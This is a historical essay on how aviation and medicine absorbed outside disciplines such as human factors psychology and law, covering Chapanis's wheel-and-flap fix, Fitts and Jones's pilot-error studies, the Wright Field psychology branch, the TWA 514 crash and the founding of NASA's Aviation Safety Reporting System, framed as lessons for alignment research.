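# How Aviation and Medicine Absorbed Outside Disciplines, and What Alignment Research Can Learn

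## What does it mean for a field to absorb an outside discipline?

Commercial flying and some branches of medicine became much safer during the twentieth century, partly because psychologists, lawyers, sociologists and engineers began working in them, and some stayed. Integration here means that another discipline's people, methods and standards enter a field and remain there. It comes in degrees, and an early success can make it look deeper than it is.

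During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces asked a psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, why bomber pilots who had just landed safely kept raising the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps, the hinged panels on the wings. Chapanis examined the cockpit rather than the pilots and found that the two switches sat close together and felt alike, so he proposed giving them different shapes. We can't tell from that change alone whether aircraft design had absorbed psychology. The air force could have changed the knobs and never spoken to a psychologist again, hired a dozen psychologists and ignored them, or let them decide whether a new cockpit was fit to fly.

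The same question now arises for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. The field developed largely within computer science, but several of its problems concern people and have long been studied in other disciplines. Developers train language models partly on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and psychologists study how such judgements go wrong. Developers, users and bystanders may want different things, and philosophers and lawyers have long considered how to decide whose wishes count. Someone also has to supervise these systems, often for long stretches in which nothing happens. Specialists in human factors, the study and design of equipment, tasks and organisations to fit human abilities, know that situation from cockpits and control rooms. Alignment researchers therefore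 have reason to learn what these disciplines know, but it is a separate question whether they need to work with people from them or only read their work.

### How groups work together without agreeing

Science studies, the history and sociology of how researchers work, has several easily confused terms for what happens when disciplines interact. Three of them concern cooperation.

The idea of a trading zone comes from the history of physics. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have separate journals, meetings and standards of proof. In *Trading Zone*, a chapter that restates the argument of the 1997 book *Image and Logic*, Galison asked how they manage to work together. Anthropologists already had an answer: two peoples can agree on the rules of an exchange while disagreeing about what the goods mean, or even what the exchange is. A trading zone is a setting, partly a physical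 place and partly a set of shared symbols, where groups coordinate their actions and beliefs locally despite broader disagreements.

Physicists in the early 1900s, for instance, had incompatible theories of the electron's mass. Hendrik Lorentz derived it from the electron's own electromagnetic field, while Einstein started from how clocks and rulers measure time and length. But both accepted that Kaufmann's measurements of fast electrons bore on their theories. Lorentz thought the results had refuted his hypothesis, while Einstein questioned how well Kaufmann had done the experiment.

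Groups that trade in this way need a shared language, and Galison borrowed two terms from linguistics to describe it. A pidgin is a simplified contact language with elements of two or more languages, and a creole is a pidgin that has grown rich enough for children to learn as their first language. The main example is the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, where ordinary circuit theory failed because microwaves are about as long as the components they pass through. The theorist Julian Schwinger first worked from the fundamental equations of electromagnetism. He later adopted the electrical engineers' "equivalent circuit", which replaces a complicated device with simple imaginary components that behave the same way from outside. After the war, Schwinger used the same strategy in quantum electrodynamics, using a few parameters to represent detail that no experiment could reach. The trade therefore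 changed the theorist's own discipline too, an effect that can't be measured by counting the physicists who worked on radar.

A boundary object is a thing, where a trading zone is a setting. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum at Berkeley whose director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories of evolution and habitat. He depended on amateur collectors who liked camping, trappers who wanted money, a patron who wanted to preserve California's wildlife and a university that wanted prestige. They cooperated through specimens, field notes and maps. Such objects are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Star and Griesemer distinguished four types:

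- repositories, such as a library or museum, from which each group takes what it needs;
- ideal types, such as a diagram or the concept of a species, which are vague enough to fit many local cases;
- coincident boundaries, such as the outline of California, which collectors filled with campsites and biologists with ecological zones;
- standardised forms, which carry the same information from scattered places.

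Later writers have often used the term "boundary object" for anything that two groups understand differently. *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, a 2010 article on the origin of the concept, argues that this usage is too loose because flexible interpretation is only one of three components. The other two are the way people arrange their information and their work around the object, and the way they move between a loose common version of it and tighter local ones.

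Interactional expertise is a person's understanding of a practice, gained through immersion in the practitioners' talk without doing the work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, noticed in the late 1990s that he could join in their technical talk although he was not a physicist. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the term "interactional expertise" to that fieldwork. Collins and Evans first used it in print in 2002.

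Collins and Evans conjecture that, in principle, no test that uses language alone could distinguish a person with full interactional expertise from a practitioner. In 2007 they looked for a case where this fails by testing blind people on the language of the sighted, and were surprised not to find one. They concede that the conjecture is hard to prove or refute, because a fair test needs people who learned only through conversation and had every chance to learn. They also suggest that this expertise fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with practitioners.

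Two groups can pool their knowledge even if only one of them learns to talk with the other. When fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, local sheep farmers knew things about their flocks and pastures that the government's scientists did not. The scientists could have used that knowledge without the farmers learning any radiation science, but they were reluctant to learn from the farmers.

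Any of the three can occur without the others. Grinnell's collectors filled in his forms without being able to discuss ecology, for example, while Collins needed no form to discuss gravitational waves. Collins and Evans complain that people invoke "trading zone" and "boundary object" as if the terms explained cooperation, when researchers still need to find out how the people involved managed to cooperate.

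### Who owns the problem

The remaining two terms concern rivalry. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) defines the first, boundary work, as attributing selected characteristics to science in order to build a social boundary around it. Scientists do this when they describe science to the public in a way that puts someone else outside it. Doing so gains them authority and careers, leaves fewer resources for rivals, and protects them from political interference.

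Gieryn's first example is John Tyndall, a physicist and popular lecturer in Victorian London, who had two rivals, the clergy and engineers. When the clergy claimed that public prayer had helped the Prince of Wales recover from typhoid, Tyndall encouraged an experiment, never run, in which the nation would pray for one hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after. Engineers were rivals because many Britons believed that self-taught mechanics had built the railways and telegraphs without help from science. No single description of science worked against both groups. Scientists could present their work as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, and Gieryn argues that they chose whichever description best supported their claim at the time. Similarly, when engineers call psychology "soft" or psychologists call engineers naive about people, the remark may be true, but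 it is also an attempt to claim authority over a subject.

A profession that successfully bids for a kind of problem wins jurisdiction, a recognised right to define and handle that problem. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, who developed the idea in 1988, defined jurisdiction as "the link between a profession and its work". In Abbott's view, as summarised in the 2025 article *Muscling in and Making Space*, a claim to jurisdiction rests on specialised knowledge that a profession can use to classify a problem, reason about it and act on it. Professions compete for these rights. For example, according to a 2019 review with the same title as Abbott's book, *The system of professions*, psychotherapists took work from the clergy, whereas lawyers and accountants negotiated a way to coexist.

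Most contests between professions end without one winning full control of the work. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists the five limited settlements that Abbott distinguished. One profession may subordinate another, keep control of the knowledge while others practise, or divide the work with an equal. It may win only a right to advise, which is the weakest form of control, or the rivals may serve different clients. The paper then applies this list to the ongoing dispute over whether nurses may prescribe drugs. Where nurses prescribe independently and from a fair range of medicines, the two professions hold full and equal jurisdiction. Elsewhere they divide the labour, with a doctor making the diagnosis and a nurse then prescribing in consultation. In a third arrangement, a team of doctors, pharmacists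 and nurses writes a protocol, and the nurse works strictly within it.

In Abbott's account, equal jurisdiction is very rare, and in most of the countries reviewed doctors kept the larger share. Nurses seemed to gain more extensive rights where the push came from a concern with efficiency. If that pattern holds in other fields, outsiders may win authority more by taking on work the host field cannot keep up with than by having the better argument. This is only a hint, because the review covers one task in one sector.

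Scholars of interdisciplinary research also distinguish three modes. In synthesis, disciplines combine into something new on roughly equal terms. In service, one discipline fills a gap that another has identified, with a clear hierarchy between the two. In antagonism, people cross disciplines because they reject how the existing ones understand the subject and want to change that understanding. The modes describe how disciplines relate, not how deeply one has absorbed another, so an outsider may serve or oppose a field whether they hold a permanent post or are only visiting. Antagonism is the easiest mode to overlook because people in the field can mistake an antagonist for someone who has failed to integrate.

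### Four degrees of integration

None of these concepts lets us compare an air force in 1943 with a hospital in 2005 or an AI laboratory today, so this report uses a rough scale of four degrees of absorption. The scale is not established in the science-studies literature, and nobody has validated it.

The lowest degree of absorption is borrowing, in which a field takes an idea or a tool without the people who understand it. The next is a service role, in which outsiders answer questions that the host field has already framed. In the third, embedding, outsiders hold permanent posts inside the host's organisations. In the highest, shared authority, they help decide what the problems are and what counts as a solution. To tell which degree a case has reached, an observer can check who holds posts, who framed the question, who can reject a result such as a design or a safety claim, and whether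 the arrangement outlived the people who set it up.

| Degree | Who holds posts | Who frames the question | Who can reject a result | What has to outlive the founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Only the host's own people | The host | The host | The tool, and somebody able to revise it |
| Service role | Outsiders visit or work on contract | The host | The host | The habit of asking |
| Embedding | Outsiders have standing posts | Mostly the host, though outsiders can propose | The host, after hearing them | The posts, through a change of chief or budget |
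| Shared authority | Outsiders have standing posts, some of them senior | Both | Either | The right to refuse, in a rule, licence or charter |

These tests were chosen because a researcher can settle most of them by checking payrolls, contracts, minutes and signatures on approvals. People's statements about how much they value one another are weaker evidence, because praise is easy to give and may itself be boundary work.

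The four tests will not always give the same result. A founder may give a trusted psychologist a veto that no document mentions. The psychologist then shares authority, but that authority may be gone a year after the founder leaves. Survival therefore differs from the other three tests in that it applies at every degree of integration. An arrangement that fails it may have been an excellent collaboration, but it fell short of integration.

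A field's arrangement with outsiders can also change over time. Theorists at the MIT radar laboratory began as visiting consultants with no desks of their own, which is a service role. By the time Schwinger was working on microwave networks, the laboratory had a theoretical section, which is embedding. The reason for sitting together was practical. One experimental physicist there complained that seminars left out too much detail, while written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread". Such an arrangement can outlive its founders if others copy it. Physicists took the wartime laboratory as the explicit model for a huge central laboratory that they planned for the American East Coast, and near the end of the war one of them asked for a factory-like building that its users could extend and alter.

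Judging by his work on the switches alone, Chapanis was in a service role, but he also reframed the question he was given. The air force had asked about pilots, and it let him answer about cockpits instead, though nothing in the arrangement obliged it to.

### The borrowed checklist

Suppose a hospital adopts the checklist from aviation. Its surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses now pause before an operation to read out a short list of items, but the hospital hires no human factors specialist. Has it absorbed an outside discipline?

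By the test of posts, this is borrowing, but borrowing may be all the hospital needs. Star and Griesemer found that Grinnell's collecting methods worked because they specified how to collect without explaining why. An amateur could correctly record where and when an animal was caught without a theory of evolution, just as a nurse can confirm a patient's name without a theory of human error. A good form lets people use some of its designer's knowledge without learning it, which is why forms spread so easily.

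The museum, however, had Grinnell. He wrote the instructions, insisted that people follow them, and understood what the data were for. He also had to keep the rules light enough for someone catching small animals in the wilderness. The hospital has the form and lacks a Grinnell. If staff begin to recite the items without looking up, or if the pause falls at the busiest moment of the preparation, somebody has to work out whether the fault lies with the staff, the wording or the timing. That is a human factors question, and nobody in the building has the job of answering it. (What happened to checklists in real hospitals is a later part of the story.)

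Small changes to the example move it along the scale. An airline captain who teaches a two-day course at the hospital briefly fills a service role. A surgeon who talks with human factors researchers for years may acquire interactional expertise, and could then notice when the list needs redesigning and know whom to ask. If the hospital makes that part of the surgeon's job, the arrangement approaches embedding, even though the hospital has hired no outsider. The posts test would miss this case, so it helps to ask what post-holders know as well as where they trained.

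In a harder case, any nurse has the right to stop an operation until the team has completed the checklist. This transfers real authority from surgeons to nurses, and that may be the most valuable thing about the checklist, but both groups already belonged to the hospital. The discipline of human factors has gained no say in what the checklist contains or whether it works. The checklist's survival can also be mistaken for absorption. A hospital may still be ticking every box twenty years after the checklist's champion retires, when nobody left can explain why an item is there.

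### Whether deeper is better

The main objection to treating the top of the scale, "shared authority," as the goal for every field is that integration takes time and can dilute standards. On this view, many fields would do better to borrow well without integrating further.

Learning to talk with specialists in another field takes considerable time. Collins began his immersion in gravitational-wave physics in the mid-1990s and found himself talking physics with the physicists only towards the end of the decade, and he was one person learning to talk about one specialty. Star and Griesemer observe that reconciling different meanings takes "substantial labour on everyone's part", so the host field has to work at it too. They also hold that people can work together successfully without consensus, which weakens the case for putting time and labour into creating it.

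Members of a host field worry that standards will fall if outsiders gain a say in matters they cannot judge. Collins and Evans share some of this fear. They do not want people to use the phrase "interactional expertise" to justify contributing to technical debates unless somebody has independently established that expertise. Standards in the outsiders' own discipline can also suffer. A psychologist who spends ten years among engineers, far from other psychologists, may fall behind in psychology and still be only a mediocre engineer.

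Galison makes what looks like the deepest version of the objection. He argues that physics is strong because it is disunified. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders each work under their own constraints, so a break in one tradition need not bring down the others, and agreement between them counts as evidence. Merging the traditions would remove both advantages. At Fermilab, the American accelerator laboratory, theorists and experimenters met at a joint seminar every Friday, and nobody tried to turn one group into the other.

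This is an argument against synthesis, but a much weaker one against shared authority, because Galison also expects rough parity among the traditions, with none entitled to dictate the field's direction. Two disciplines can keep separate training, journals and standards while each has the power to refuse. A service role keeps them separate without giving them parity, since the host can hear the outsider's objection and still do as it likes. The objection is therefore a sound warning about blending disciplines and about cost, but it does not show that outsiders should only advise.

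Whether absorbing a discipline is worth the effort is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the problem. If the host field has framed its question correctly, a competent consultant can answer it and leave. When the framing is wrong, as it was with the pilots and their wheels, a consultant helps only if people in the host field are willing to hear that they asked the wrong question.

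Useful evidence would come from comparing similar organisations that have absorbed a discipline to different degrees. The comparison would cover accidents or errors, the time taken to reach decisions, and whether the embedded specialists' work still meets the standards of their own discipline. If hospitals or laboratories that rely on consultants did as well as those with standing specialists, and reached decisions faster, the objection would hold for that kind of problem. Simple comparisons will mislead, though, because rich and careful organisations are more likely to hire specialists and would probably have fewer accidents anyway. Better evidence comes from specialist posts that appear or disappear for unrelated reasons, such as a regulator's deadline that reaches some organisations before others, or a budget cut that removes only the specialist.

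## How did psychologists get into aircraft design?

Psychologists entered military aviation to find the best ways to select and train pilots. Engineers designed the aircraft, and for several years hardly anyone asked psychologists about them. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, complained that psychologists had usually accepted the engineers' work as a "fait accompli". Paul Fitts headed the psychology unit at Wright Field, the US air force's engineering base in Ohio, and had spent four years trying to change that.

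Frederick Bartlett's group at Cambridge University was among the first to apply psychology to machine design. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), the group began studying the design of equipment for aircraft and armoured vehicles in 1939. One member investigated how well people keep watch over long periods, and others studied which way a control should move in relation to the display it drives. Also in 1939, the US National Research Council set up a Committee on Aviation Psychology. The psychologists it supported at the University of Maryland still studied the pilot rather than the equipment, using a polygraph in flight to see whether bodily tension affected how well student pilots flew.

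The US Army's programme was much larger. The army recruited the psychologist John Flanagan to set it up in 1940, and by the summer of 1945 it had about 200 officers, 750 enlisted men and 500 civilians. Most of the psychologists in uniform selected and trained aircrew. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) explained that an interest in design grew out of that work, because people who measure how well crews perform often discover which equipment crews struggle to use.

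### The wheels and the flaps

In 1943 Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis was the only psychologist at Wright Field, and he had no part in the equipment research then going on elsewhere. Pilots of the P-47 fighter and the B-17 and B-25 bombers kept raising their wheels after landing. Roscoe writes that the wheel and flap controls in these planes were side by side, and in most cases were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. Chapanis could compare these planes with the C-47 transport, whose two controls were apart and worked in quite different ways. C-47 copilots never raised the wheels after landing, although some of them should have if carelessness explained the mistake.

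The air force put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control, a quick fix along the lines Chapanis had proposed. This technique, called shape coding, let pilots tell the two controls apart by touch. Pilots of the modified aircraft stopped making the mistake, and the two shapes became standard worldwide after the war.

The C-47's controls differed from those of the other aircraft in both position and feel, so the comparison can't show which mattered. The fix is better evidence because it changed the controls' feel but not their position. But Roscoe gives no accident counts from before or after the fix, and he was writing half a century later, largely from his own recollections and correspondence with people of his generation. Fitts's 1947 volume, which came from the same base, has two chapters on the coding of control knobs but no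 index entry for Chapanis. In *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, an anonymous poster on an aviation-history forum doubts that the B-17 or the P-47 still had the fault by 1943 and considers the B-25 a more likely culprit, but this is only a lead for a historian to follow up.

The confusion itself is better documented than the story. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper report on a post-war air force study of flyers' experiences, attributed half of all the reported errors to operating the wrong control. It gave the example of a pilot who lowers the flaps instead of the landing gear.

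Joseph Weitz, a psychologist at the air forces' School of Aviation Medicine in Texas, tested shape coding in an experiment. He showed people a red and a green light in one of four arrangements, each of which called for pulling a different control. After they had practised for several minutes, he rearranged the controls. When all the handles were alike, people did much worse than a comparison group whose controls had not moved. When each handle kept its own shape and colour, the drop in performance was small enough to be due to chance.

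Weitz then hid the controls behind a screen to simulate a dark cockpit. Moving them now made performance considerably worse with either kind of handle, though people with shaped handles did better throughout. Shape coding helped, but it didn't fully make up for moving a control from where people had learned to find it. In another of Weitz's experiments, performance fell little when the shapes changed but the positions stayed the same. Air forces therefore had reason to standardise both position and shape to reduce mistakes.

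### A psychology branch among the engineers

On 29 May 1945 Army Air Forces headquarters ordered Wright Field to set up a unit for psychological research on equipment. The Psychology Branch, led by Fitts, opened on 1 July and was the last unit of the wartime programme to open. Roscoe counts 21 officers, 25 enlisted men and 10 civilians in its first year, about 4% of the whole programme. According to Fitts's staff list, many of them served for only a few months.

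The small branch belonged to the Aero Medical Laboratory, one of 15 laboratories in the division that developed the air forces' equipment, so its psychologists worked alongside the people who designed cockpits, instruments and gunsights. Anthropologists, also outsiders, had already measured airmen's bodies at the laboratory and convinced engineers that human dimensions mattered in an aircraft. Fitts credited the anthropologists with the psychologists' cordial reception.

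The branch also got money easily. Walter Grether, who arrived in August 1945 and later succeeded Fitts, describes this in his memoir of the branch in Green, Self and Ellifritt (1995), *50 Years of Human Engineering*. Other projects in the laboratory passed on their surplus funds, so the psychologists were "hustling" to write specifications for equipment and for research that universities could do. Engineering laboratories also offered money if the branch would supervise research in their areas.

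Grether also recalls that each laboratory had its own equipment to develop, and that its engineers talked freely about their operators' problems once they understood that the psychologists had not come to take over that work. Some of these problems were well suited to experiments. The psychologists could answer others from the existing literature, and for some they had no answer. They politely declined a proposal to study extrasensory perception as a substitute for radio.

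Working for engineers changed how the psychologists did research. Psychologists usually tested whether two conditions differed by more than chance. Fitts thought this was seldom enough for a designer, who has to trade one demand against another and needs to know, for example, how much accuracy pilots lose as a dial gets smaller. Findings had the most effect while engineers were still making the first drawings, because changing equipment already in service was expensive and crews then had to unlearn the old version. Fitts therefore wanted psychologists to anticipate the next aircraft and have answers ready.

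The branch also took in pilots, navigators and bombardiers, some with no training in psychology, because they knew what crews did in flight. Julien Christensen, a former navigator, flew on 15-hour missions and noted every five seconds what the navigator was doing. He also studied the errors navigators made with their standard plotter, the instrument for drawing a course on a chart, and designed a better one that the air force adopted. The plotter was one of the few finished products the branch produced.

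### Asking pilots about their mistakes

Accident records contained little about what had gone wrong in the cockpit, often because the pilot had died. Fitts and Captain Richard Jones therefore asked pilots about their errors. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022), in 1947 they analysed 460 errors in operating controls, which they had gathered through interviews and written reports. They used the same method to study 270 errors in reading instruments, reported in the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947).

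For the instrument study, Fitts and Jones asked each pilot to describe in detail one error he had made, or had seen someone else make, in reading an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions. Serving pilots from several commands and former pilots at universities replied. Fitts and Jones accepted only factual accounts from the person who made the error or an eyewitness, and they kept every account anonymous. They then sorted the accounts into nine categories by what had gone wrong between the instrument and its reader.

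| Kind of error | Example | Share of the 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument with several pointers or a rotating dial | Reading the altimeter wrong by 1,000 feet | 18% |
| Reversing the meaning of an indication | Mistaking the direction of a bank, and so making it steeper | 17% |
| Misunderstanding a signal | Taking a colleague's reach for a control as a sign to raise the wheels | 14% |
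| Failing to read a dial clearly | Dirt, vibration or poor lighting | 14% |
| Mistaking one instrument for another | Confusing the engine's pressure gauge with its speed gauge | 13% |
| Trusting an instrument that was not working | Following a dead flight indicator | 9% |
| Misreading a scale | Taking an "8" on the compass for 8 degrees instead of 80 | 6% |
| Suffering an illusion | Feeling a turn that the instruments did not show | 5% |
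| Forgetting to look | Taking off without checking the fuel gauge | 4% |

The 1,000-foot altimeter error alone made up 13% of the accounts. Fitts and Jones concluded that better design should eliminate most errors of these kinds, but only after much more research.

The study counted errors without counting the chances to make them. If pilots look at the altimeter ten times as often as the compass, ten times as many altimeter errors would mean that the two instruments are equally easy to misread. The sample also leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that killed everyone who could have described them. Fitts and Jones reported that mistakes were not confined to pilots of any particular experience level. Their accounts show that experienced pilots misread instruments, but don't show whether they did so as often as beginners. Fitts presented the method as a way to find problems to investigate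 and left measurement to experiments.

In *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989) adapted the original questions to compare flying with driving and using computers. The original categories for control errors carried over better than those for instruments, and drivers and computer users made very similar control errors.

### From pilot error to design error

The air force consistently attributed about 75% of major accidents to pilot error. Grether thought that many of these were really designers' errors that had led the pilot into a mistake. A pilot who raises the wheels on the runway has still pulled the wrong lever, and a more attentive pilot might not have. But if many pilots make the same mistake in one cockpit and none make it in another, changing the cockpit will prevent more accidents than reprimanding the pilots. Fitts added that small design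 changes often improved performance more than months of training or careful selection did.

The air force then put the main controls and instruments in standard places, so that pilots who changed aircraft no longer had to learn a new layout, and gave the main controls distinct shapes. The Aircraft Laboratory's engineers made both changes. The psychologists contributed by testing which knobs people can recognise by touch and how accurately pilots can reach for a control. They also recorded pilots' eye movements in flight to help decide how to arrange the six main flight instruments.

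Grether compared nine altimeter displays, with pilots and college students as readers. Unlike the survey, his experiment controlled how often people read each display. The standard altimeter, which had three pointers, was slow to read and produced many errors, most commonly a reading exactly 1,000 feet too high. A pilot who makes that mistake can fly into a mountain he expects to clear. With a single pointer and a counter for the thousands, people made almost no errors, and several other laboratories got similar results. But the engineers responsible for altimeters would not give up the three-pointer design, which was mechanically reliable. They changed it about 20 years later, when air traffic control needed an instrument that could transmit altitude to the ground automatically.

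Engineers were not always wrong when they refused. The artificial horizon shows a pilot how the aircraft is tilted, and its moving bar stands for the horizon. Experiments in Britain and the United States found that people more naturally treated the bar as the aircraft. The engineers never seriously considered reversing the display, and Grether later decided that they were probably right. The eventual standard instrument was a stabilised sphere that can show any attitude, even upside down, which as far as he knew the reversed display could not do.

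Changing the label from "pilot error" to "design error" also shifted responsibility for the remedy from the people who select, train and discipline pilots to the people who design cockpits. Psychologists already had a secure place in the first group, so they were moving a problem out of their own field and into the engineers', while arguing that the engineers could not solve it alone. Fitts made this argument tactfully, writing that engineers had long known that they should design for the operator, but had mostly "lacked the scientific data".

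The psychologists won something close to a right to advise, the weakest of Abbott's settlements. The Aero Medical Laboratory report on instruments ends with a request that the engineering laboratories review its suggestions for the instruments "for which each of these laboratories is responsible". Fitts's branch had standing posts and chose much of its own research, which amounts to embedding, but it had no authority to reject an altimeter.

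The old label of pilot error remained in use. *Human Factors That Cause Aircraft Accidents* (1956) attributed 67% of the 1955 air force accidents with a known cause to human factors, the largest of which was pilot error. But it also looked for causes behind the errors, such as unfamiliarity with the aircraft.

### Laboratories, contracts and graduates

As the war ended, many of the psychologists left the forces, and three of them built university groups that trained their successors. Alexander Williams, who had been a psychologist and a naval aviator, opened the Aviation Psychology Laboratory at the University of Illinois on 1 January 1946. Chapanis joined Johns Hopkins University on the same day. There he concentrated on writing, and in 1949 he and two co-authors published the field's first textbook, *Applied Experimental Psychology*. An introductory course by Chapanis and Garner, *Lectures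 on Men and Machines*, circulated as a restricted military document. Fitts left Wright Field in 1949 to open a laboratory at Ohio State University. According to Roscoe, these three universities produced most of the engineering psychologists of the period.

The armed forces paid for much of this. The Psychology Branch at Wright Field assigned a general problem to a university and left it largely free to design the experiments. The Navy had its own programme, and its contract with the Illinois laboratory ran for 20 years, long enough for many students to finish their doctorates.

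Contracts could also save research that would have ended when the researchers left the military. In the summer of 1946 two naval psychologists filmed pilots on scheduled transport flights, and the Navy then demobilised the officers on the project. A contract with The Psychological Corporation, a New York firm, paid for the analysis. *An Analysis of Pilots' Performances in Multi-Engine Aircraft (R5D)* (1947) found that pilots often had to operate controls up to 15 inches beyond the reach of their fingertips.

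Roscoe, Williams's first student at Illinois, received his doctorate in 1950. Two years later Hughes Aircraft recruited him to organise a cockpit research group. Fitts's first students finished in 1952, and one of them went to Lockheed. Martin, an aircraft company, hired five of Williams's students in the mid-1950s. Several manufacturers had first hired psychologists of any kind and then found, as Roscoe puts it, that "not all psychologists were alike". Roscoe had an interest in saying so, but the companies did go on to hire the specialists. Some put them in groups with names like "human factors engineering", and others put them in the interiors group, which handled cockpit layouts, seats, galleys and carpets.

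Psychologists came closest to sharing authority on the expert committees of the 1950s. In 1951 Fitts led a group, nearly all of them psychologists, that reported on how the country's air navigation and traffic control system should work. Such a committee could define the problem but only recommend a solution. Engineering was also changing psychology. Psychologists had to learn some electrical engineering to understand a 1954 study of manual control by the engineer Henry Birmingham and the psychologist Franklin Taylor.

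After the war the air force built up a Personnel and Training Research Center, with laboratories at nine bases. It was the largest employer of military psychologists, but it proved the least secure. The air force dismantled it in 1958, and most of the psychologists went back to universities, while others found civilian research posts. The Illinois laboratory closed for a time in 1965. Roscoe gives no reason for the dismantling or the closure. If the 20-year Navy contract began soon after the Illinois laboratory opened, it would have run out at about the time of the closure, but he does not connect the two.

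By then the field no longer depended on any one sponsor or laboratory. Its graduates worked for manufacturers, the military and other universities, and Roscoe returned to Illinois in the 1970s to run aviation research there. The branch at Wright Field survived its founder's departure and the cuts of 1958. At the end of 1994 it was called the Fitts Human Engineering Division and had a staff of 86.

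## How did aviation come to use lawyers, physicians and social psychologists?

After the war, Fitts and Jones collected reports of pilots' mistakes through individual studies. In 1976, after a crash that several people had warned about, the United States set up a permanent program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else who sees something unsafe in flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, and the space agency NASA runs it. A physician helped design it as a research tool, and a lawyer worked out its legal protections and later became its director.

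### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying to Washington National Airport when bad weather forced it to divert to Dulles. It was at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from Dulles when the controller cleared it for the approach without mentioning an altitude. "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," the captain said, and the crew began to descend. They levelled off at about 1,800 feet in cloud and hit Mount Weather, in Virginia, about 25 miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died.

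FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* explains that the approach chart had two drawings. The view from above gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the view from the side began much closer to the airport and showed only 1,800 feet. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down, but the crew decided it did not apply because they had their clearance and expected the controller to mention any restriction that still mattered. The controller thought the crew was doing its own navigation and was responsible for staying clear of the ground.

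Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered their error after landing and reported it to a new programme inside United, which warned its other pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, there was then no way to share such a warning with other airlines.

The missing channel between airlines is only part of the explanation. A channel could have warned the TWA crew, but it would not have made the FAA act on a confusion it had known about for years. The accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records that the US Air Force questioned the procedure in 1967. TWA wrote to the FAA in July 1970 and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study and that December issued a notice telling controllers to guard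 against misunderstandings, but it cancelled the notice six months later. United's warning also reached the FAA. In *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), Linda Connell, a later director of the reporting system, says the FAA did not know what to do with the warning.

### Why the FAA could not collect the reports

In May 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme. It offered to waive discipline for everyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days, with exceptions such as accidents, crimes and recklessness. It also promised to protect names, on written request, as far as the law allowed. But the reports went to FAA headquarters, so pilots had to confess to the agency that could suspend their certificates. The FAA's circular announcing the programme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), acknowledged that many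 incidents might go unreported because people feared enforcement.

Pilots and controllers also remembered an earlier scheme. According to Eisenbraun's legal history, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), the FAA collected reports of near collisions from 1968 to 1971. People who had supplied the data believed that the FAA manipulated or omitted some of it. After about a year the FAA withdrew the immunity it had offered, reports fell sharply, and the FAA abandoned the scheme. Most aviation organisations therefore opposed the 1975 programme. Connell recalls that it received no reports in its first six months, but Eisenbraun writes that reporting rose about tenfold once NASA took over, which implies that there had been a few.

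The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the information itself, and proposed NASA instead. NASA had no power to discipline anyone, and its Ames Research Center in California already had scientists, engineers and medical experts studying human factors in flying. In August 1975 the two agencies signed an agreement. The FAA would provide the money and the limited immunity, while NASA would set the policy, receive the reports, remove the names and analyse what remained. A committee from the aviation organisations and government would advise NASA. The system opened on 15 April 1976.

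Before recommending the system to their members, the organisations obtained agreement that NASA's database would leave out the airline's name and the aircraft's make and model. Without makes and models, nobody could use the database to compare one type of aircraft with another, as Chapanis had done to trace the confusion between wheels and flaps. According to the FAA, the database left out makes and models until 1995.

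An early account, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counts 1,464 reports in the first quarter of operation. In that time, NASA sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards and received responses to 108 of them.

### One report, from pilot to alert

One moonless night in the 1970s, a controller cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot did so after crossing the mountains, and the controller gave him a new heading. Worried about the terrain, the pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. After landing, he was told that staying clear of the ground had been his responsibility. He had survived nearly the same misunderstanding that killed the people on Flight 514, so he was able to write to NASA and describe it.

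A report like his arrives on a form with a detachable strip that carries the reporter's name and contact details. In the procedure that Reynard, the system's long-serving director, described in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a lawyer who knows aviation reads the report first. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and reports of accidents go to the NTSB, both with the name attached. The lawyer does not look for breaches of the FAA's regulations.

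An analyst with experience as a pilot or controller then studies the report and may telephone the reporter for details. In the early years, analysts tried to call the reporter for about 16% of reports and reached about 70% of the people they called. When the analyst has no more questions, NASA stamps the strip and mails it back to the reporter as proof that the report exists. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so it no longer knows who sent the report. The analyst also removes names, companies and anything else that could identify someone, and replaces airports with "ZZZ". After a second analyst has checked the coding, the report enters the database and NASA destroys the original.

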